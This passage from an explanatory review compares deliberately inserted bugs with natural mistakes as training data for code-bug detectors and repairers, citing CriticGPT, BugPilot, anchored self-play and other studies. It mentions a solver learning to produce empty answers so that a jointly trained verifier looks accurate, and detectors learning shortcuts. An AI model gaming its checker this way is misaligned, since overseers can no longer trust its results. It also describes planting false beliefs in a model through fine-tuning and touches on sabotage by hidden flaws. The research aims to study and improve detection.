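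Chauhan and colleagues then planted a different kind of mistake by fine-tuning the model on hundreds of examples in which "at most *n*" meant "less than *n*". Some were questions with worked answers, and others were programs with the wrong comparison. The model misread the phrase in 92% of its attempts after this training, and in 75% after a weaker version.

For these tasks, the model wrote a one-sentence description and a program to carry it out, then had to predict the result from the description alone. In the list 3, 7, 9, two values are at most 7, but the model misread "at most" and wrote a program that counts one. The program's output serves as the answer key, so the key is wrong every time the program runs. The key contained this misreading in all 431 tasks that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model was right in at most 3% of its attempts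 in any run.

The same problem could reverse the labels in a bug game. Suppose the supposedly correct version of `can_withdraw` already used `<` by mistake. An inserter that changed it to `<=` would repair the function, but the two versions would give different results when the balance and the amount were both 50. A validity check that only compared outputs would record the repair as a bug, and the detector would learn to flag the correct version.

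Tests can inherit mistakes this way too. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tests caught about 14% of faults when a model wrote them from faulty code, compared with 25% otherwise.

The model did better when the answer key came from a program written by an earlier version of it, from before the mistake was planted. After three rounds, the trained model read "at most" correctly in 23% to 58% of its attempts across four runs. The longest run reached 88% after six rounds. This is a best case, because the researchers knew that the earlier version didn't share the planted mistake. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which model is free of a particular error.

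Even a correct answer key can have little effect. Chauhan and colleagues had also planted the belief that "the *k*-th smallest" counts from zero, and the model followed it in 99% to 100% of its attempts. The system trained only on tasks that the model solved in one to seven of its eight attempts. The model usually failed all eight attempts at the tasks that could have corrected the belief, so most of them never reached training. In the longest run with the better key, six rounds reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96%.

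### A correction that creates a new mistake

Training on the better key also taught the model a new error. When the limit was missing from the list, the model began to count the next value above it. One of its solutions counted 17 as a price of at most 16. In the run that reached 88% on the original test, the share of attempts that counted too many values in such lists rose from 7% to 46%.

The training tasks did little to discourage this. Only four of 10,924 tasks about "at most" had a list that did not contain the limit. In all the others, the correct rule and "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit" gave the same answer. The system also chose which solutions to keep by their final answers alone. In 11% of the solutions the researchers could check, the model had listed a value above the limit, but its final answer still matched the answer key. They could not tell which of these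 two causes mattered more.

They tried to fix the gap by asking the model for tasks in which the limit was missing. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check met the request. The model often changed the description instead, for example by adding that the limit itself did not count. That wording made the misreading correct, so the better key matched it.

The researchers had used agreement between the two keys to find the tasks they wanted, so their filter selected these altered ones. The original misreading then took longer to correct. No one has tested whether suitable tasks would have prevented the new error.

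A bug detector could learn a similar shortcut. If an inserter only replaces `<=` with `<`, a detector that flags every `<` will catch all its bugs. Clean samples would expose the shortcut only if enough of them contain a correct `<`.

### How to tell progress from drift

A training run needs some problems with known answers that neither player uses for training. Even 100 of them can reveal a gap like Zhou's, since accuracy measured on 100 answers has a standard error of at most five percentage points. The check has to continue throughout training because early improvement can precede a collapse. The problems should also include cases close to the mistake that training is meant to correct, such as lists without the limit.

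Even when correct labels are available, each player also needs opponents from outside the training, such as the frozen, earlier and external ones that Pahwa and colleagues use. *V<sub>1</sub>* (2026), which trains a solver and a verifier together using known test results, warns that the solver may start to produce empty answers if the verifier's training includes pairs of wrong solutions. Those answers are easy to reject, so the verifier can look accurate without having learned to check a serious attempt. Outside judges can't replace known answers, however, because they may miss the same bugs as the detector.

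The third measurement is the false-alarm rate on a fixed set of clean work. Pahwa and colleagues also limit this rate during training. The clean set should include correct work that looks like the inserter's usual flaws, because a detector that has learned a shortcut will wrongly flag that work first.

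## Do the inserted flaws resemble the mistakes that people and models make by accident?

Inserted flaws usually don't closely resemble accidental mistakes, although that depends on what counts as resemblance. Researchers who call inserted flaws realistic may mean any of three things.

Resemblance may mean that the inserted flaws come in the same mix of types as accidental ones. To measure this, researchers sort both sets into categories, such as wrong values and missing edge cases, and compare each category's share. BugLab's trained inserter did slightly worse than random choice by this measure.

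They may instead mean that a reader can't tell an inserted flaw from an accidental one. Researchers could test this by showing people or a trained classifier some of each and asking which is which. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from good ones. Small models did poorly, which shows only that the bugs were well hidden. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) describes a study with the same limitation, in which 97 people had to decide whether edits to Java programs were bugs or harmless.

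Someone who wants a good detector needs to know whether inserted flaws are as useful for training as accidental ones. To test this, researchers can train one detector on inserted flaws and another on the same number of accidental flaws, then compare how well the two find accidental flaws that were in neither training set.

### When people plant the bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT shows that planted bugs can differ greatly from natural ones and still be useful. To create its training data, contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Each bug was supposed to be one that the existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this strictly. They updated that critic twice during the project, so this was a slow bug-insertion game in which people inserted the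 bugs.

For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and human reviewers found them harder to catch. Part of that difference arises because someone had already caught every natural bug in the set, which therefore excluded the accidental bugs that people overlook.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and in 63% on natural bugs. But McAleese and colleagues found that, from training on inserted bugs, the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. On natural bugs, it was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT until they added a search step that produced longer critiques.

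Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated grading by GPT-4. The researchers suspect this is because contractors often disagree about which critique is better unless they know of a specific bug that a critique should mention. If so, the inserted bugs helped because somebody knew where they were, and they didn't have to resemble accidental bugs to be useful in this way.

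The evidence on natural flaws that people miss is mixed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. The comparison favours the critic, because people rechecked only the answers it had flagged.

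The results were worse for competition programming. The researchers generated many solutions to hard problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. An early critic did not significantly help people choose between them. Bugs like these, which are both natural and hard to find, matter most.

McAleese and colleagues called the mismatch between inserted and natural bugs a key limitation, and suggested training models to insert bugs more like a model's own mistakes. *SPC* and the security game by Pahwa and colleagues both train inserters, but neither rewards them for producing flaws that resemble accidental ones.

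### Natural mistakes also differ from one another

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* introduces a test that holds the programming task fixed and varies only where the bug came from. For each of 127 Python tasks, it has four faulty programs:

- a correct solution in which an annotator made one to four small edits,
- a wrong solution by GPT-5-mini that an annotator then edited,
- a wrong solution by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B,
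- a wrong solution by gpt-oss-20b.

People planted the first kind of bug on purpose, although the paper calls these bugs "human-written". Only the last two kinds are purely accidental, because the models that made them were trying to solve the task.

Here the planted bugs were easier to deal with than the natural ones, the opposite of what OpenAI found. Given the test output, GPT-5.2 repaired 68% of the planted bugs, 45% of Qwen's mistakes and 50% of gpt-oss's. The two results are compatible, because whether inserted flaws are harder than real ones depends heavily on how the researchers collected the real ones. Here the real ones came from models that failed a task and may have misunderstood it from the start, whereas a planted bug sits in an otherwise correct solution. OpenAI's natural bugs were the ones that people had noticed.

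Qwen also often misused a library, while gpt-oss more often missed an edge case. The researchers compared the edits using an *embedding* model, which represents similar edits with similar lists of numbers. The bugs most similar to a given bug by this measure came from its own source more often than from any other, even when that source was one of the two accidental ones.

This complicates the test of whether a reader can tell inserted flaws from natural ones. A classifier that separates the two perfectly might separate one model's accidental flaws from another's just as well. To show that inserted flaws are unusually artificial, researchers would have to show that they differ more from natural flaws than natural flaws from different sources differ from each other.

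### How much real bugs add

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A detector trained on inserted bugs faces two such shifts, because real bugs are of different kinds and are rarer than the bugs in its training data.

He and colleagues separated the two. The first stage of their training used about 150,000 random bugs of one type and as many clean functions. The second stage used mostly clean functions from real projects, plus 626 real variable misuses or 872 real wrong operators, depending on the bug type. In a control, they kept the clean code and replaced each real bug with an inserted one. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

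| Second stage of training | Warnings, variable misuse | Bugs located, of 336 | Warnings, wrong operator | Bugs located, of 491 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,470 | 85 | about 2,490 | 222 |
| Clean code and inserted bugs | 59 | 19 | 108 | 27 |
| Clean code and real bugs | 71 | 44 | 413 | 211 |

The last two rows use the same number of second-stage bugs and differ only in whether those bugs are real or random. With real bugs, the detector located more than twice as many variable misuses and nearly eight times as many wrong operators, and a larger share of its warnings were right. The experiment didn't test bugs from a trained adversary.

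The amount of clean code in the training set also mattered. When He and colleagues raised the number of clean functions per real bug from one to the full ratio, average precision, which summarises precision across all alarm thresholds, rose from 7.4% to 21.0% for variable misuses and from 19.8% to 39.9% for wrong operators. A training set whose bugs are all real can therefore still be unrealistic if it has too few clean functions.

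Training the detector to find variable misuses still required random bugs. Without them, it classified every function as clean. *DeepBugs* (2018) had argued that training on bugs made by simple code changes produces detectors that work on real code. This seems to be true when such bugs are used as a first stage of training.

A detector trained on real fixes is also biased, because it learns to flag whatever programmers happen to fix. He and colleagues ran their detector on recent open-source code and inspected 100 of its wrong-operator warnings. Only six were bugs. Another 80 were breaches of good practice, mostly comparisons such as `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. The training data included fixes of this kind, so part of the large gain on wrong operators may come from learning a style preference. With those warnings filtered out, 37 of another 100 wrong-operator warnings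 were bugs. Of 100 variable-misuse warnings, 50 were bugs.

### Why covering the likely errors was not enough

If inserted errors are too artificial, an obvious remedy is to study the errors a model makes and insert the same ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. There was no adversary, and each model had to correct its own reasoning instead of criticising someone else's.

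The researchers first looked at the mistakes that models made after ordinary training, then wrote rules to imitate them. In multiplication, the rules added or dropped a carry, changed one or two digits, or shifted a result by a small amount. In Sudoku, the rules produced illegal moves or moves that didn't yet follow from the board.

The researchers then inserted one to four errors at random places in one-fifth of the worked solutions. After each error, they added a sentence admitting the mistake, followed by the correct step. For example, a solution might contain 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, then the admission, then the correct sum of 96,252. Training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the error.

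The researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The error was either inserted or made naturally by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the model acknowledged the mistake in its next step.

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
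| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models also didn't always fix the errors they noticed. Qwen corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. Overall accuracy rose by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by roughly ten points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma.

The inserted errors covered nearly all of the natural ones. For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication mistakes and ran the error-inserting rules 10,000 times at the step where each mistake had occurred. The rules produced the exact natural mistake at least once in 95% to 99% of cases.

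The likely explanation is that an error's location matters as well as its type. Most randomly placed errors fall on steps that the model can do correctly. It can learn to object whenever a written number differs from its own calculation, as when it reads 106,252 but calculates 96,252. This doesn't help it catch its own mistakes, because in those cases its calculation produces the wrong number. Consistent with this explanation, when a model admitted a natural error but failed to correct it, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

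They measured coverage only for multiplication, so the steepest fall, in Sudoku, may partly reflect errors that the rules missed. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% is better evidence, because the rules covered 99% of its natural mistakes. The scoring was also strict, since a model that noticed an error two steps later got no credit.

The problem may be milder for a separate detector, which doesn't necessarily share the writer's wrong belief. An adversary may also help, because rewarding an inserter for evasion favors errors that agree with the detector's own calculation, and random placement rarely finds those. This study didn't test either possibility.

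### Inserting realistic bugs without an opponent

SemSeed, which Patra and Pradel introduced in 2021, creates bugs by learning patterns from real fixes and applying them in reverse. According to *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023), it takes the code before and after a fix and replaces the names and values with placeholders. Its dataset contains 3,600 reversed fixes from 100 JavaScript projects.

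Suppose a programmer once fixed a bug by changing `count < limit` to `count <= limit`. Reversing that fix gives a pattern that turns `A <= B` into `A < B`, which could be applied to `amount <= balance` in the withdrawal function from earlier. The new bug would be based on a real mistake, though not necessarily one that anyone has made in that kind of function. Patterns lose information, according to He and colleagues, who prefer to train on the real bugs directly. Richter and Wehrheim instead trained their inserter to learn what ordinary code looks like, without using any real bugs.

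Another way is to collect the bugs a model makes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to an existing project without breaking anything. If an existing test then failed, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same agent to introduce a subtle bug.

They then collected successful repairs of each kind of bug and used 1,200 of them to train Qwen3-32B, which had already trained on about 5,600 other repairs. The last row below shows the model's score on SWE-bench Verified after this extra training, compared with 49.9% before it. The "Real issues" column also comes from SWE-bench Verified.

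| | Real issues | Reversed human edits | Deliberate bugs | Accidents while adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in tokens | 394 | 353 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.8% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Score after extra training | not tested | 50.7% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

The deliberate bugs were about as large as real ones but did not raise the score. The accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types and raised the score by two points, even though the changes that caused them were 11 times as large as those for real issues. An inserted bug can therefore be realistic in one way and very unrealistic in another.

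However, the two-point gain is only about ten issues out of 500, and a 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse after the same extra training (41.1% to 40.4%). The prompt also complicates the comparison between accidental and deliberate bugs. Most of the deliberate bugs involved stale stored data or unintended changes to shared data, which are the sort of bugs the prompt had suggested. A different prompt might have produced a more natural mixture.

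Sonwane and colleagues point out that if a model became good enough to add features without breaking anything, it would stop producing accidental bugs to learn from.

### When an adversary has the better case

The main argument for using an adversary is that collections of natural bugs leave out the ones nobody found. OpenAI's set contained only bugs that a person had caught, and reversing a fix can only recreate a bug that somebody fixed. An inserter that imitates these collections is likely to miss the same kinds of bugs. An inserter rewarded for evading detection at least searches among the flaws that detectors miss, though these may not be the flaws that programmers leave behind.

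The case for using inserted flaws is stronger when the concern is sabotage, because a real attacker would also hide the flaw deliberately. The worst-case guarantee from the two-bug example also becomes valuable. But an inserter trained against one detector may not behave like a human attacker, and the published vulnerabilities that Pahwa and colleagues used as their real-world test mostly test whether a detector can find accidental flaws.

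For ordinary mistakes, the evidence favours imitating real bugs over using an adversary. The control by He and colleagues changed only whether the bugs were real, and the effect was large. No experiment with an adversary shows as large a gain on natural bugs from an equally well-controlled comparison. But imitation needs real examples, and there may be only a few hundred of them.

### Combining the two

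A game can start the inserter off with real mistakes. *SWE-growth* begins with 101 issues that developers had resolved. In each round, it builds new examples for the inserter from tasks that the student failed, partly by reversing the developers' changes. But the inserter's reward does nothing to keep its bugs realistic after that.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* keeps the real examples in play throughout. It uses a reference set of 900 bugs, drawn equally from the four sources described earlier but from different tasks. The repairer practises on some of these bugs alongside the inserter's. The inserter also earns a bonus for resembling them:

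reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity).

The difficulty reward is 1 if the repairer fixes the bug in one, two or three of its four attempts, and −0.2 if it succeeds in none or all of them. The similarity score compares the embedding of the inserter's edit with those of the five closest reference bugs. Because the recent average is subtracted from this score, the inserter gains only when a bug resembles the reference set more than its recent bugs did on average.

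The next table shows the share of bugs that each repairer fixed. The last column combines the two models' accidental mistakes.

| Training | Planted by people | Model's mistake, edited by people | Accidental model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| Frozen inserter, with reference bugs | 58.3% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 10.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% |

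After ordinary self-play, the repairer fixed 27 of 254 accidental mistakes, no better than the 29 it fixed with a frozen inserter. With the anchored version, it fixed 54. When the researchers limited the inserter to a list of possible edits, much as BugLab does, the repairer fixed only 9, half as many as before training.

Ordinary self-play's repair rate on bugs that people had planted or edited also fell after rising early in training, while the repairer kept improving on bugs from a fixed version of the inserter. In a separate comparison, ordinary self-play averaged 20.9% across the four sources, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Using separate models for the two roles didn't help, so sharing weights was not the cause.

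The anchored version had an advantage on its own test because its reference bugs came from the same four sources. On DebugBench, an outside collection, it scored 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play and 55.0% with no training. Its lead over ordinary self-play was 1.6 points there, much smaller than the 7 points on its own test. Embedding similarity is also a crude measure of realism. In one published example, the anchored inserter removed the code that skips duplicates, mishandled an error and returned the wrong value, all in one short function. A programmer might make any one of these mistakes, but would be less likely to make all three at once.

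### Has anyone compared them at equal budget?

No published study appears to have trained one detector on an adversary's bugs and another on the same number of imitated bugs, then tested both on accidental mistakes.

The anchored experiment comes closest to testing whether this resemblance matters. With roughly equal computing power and the same reference bugs, the repairer averaged 27.9% with a frozen inserter, 29.5% with one that learned from the repairer's results, and 36.1% when that inserter also earned the similarity bonus. Resemblance therefore seems to have contributed more than adaptation did. But no inserter earned the similarity bonus alone, so the experiment can't show whether the opponent was worth having. It also measured repair instead of detection, and it rewarded the inserter for bugs of medium difficulty rather than bugs that nobody could find.
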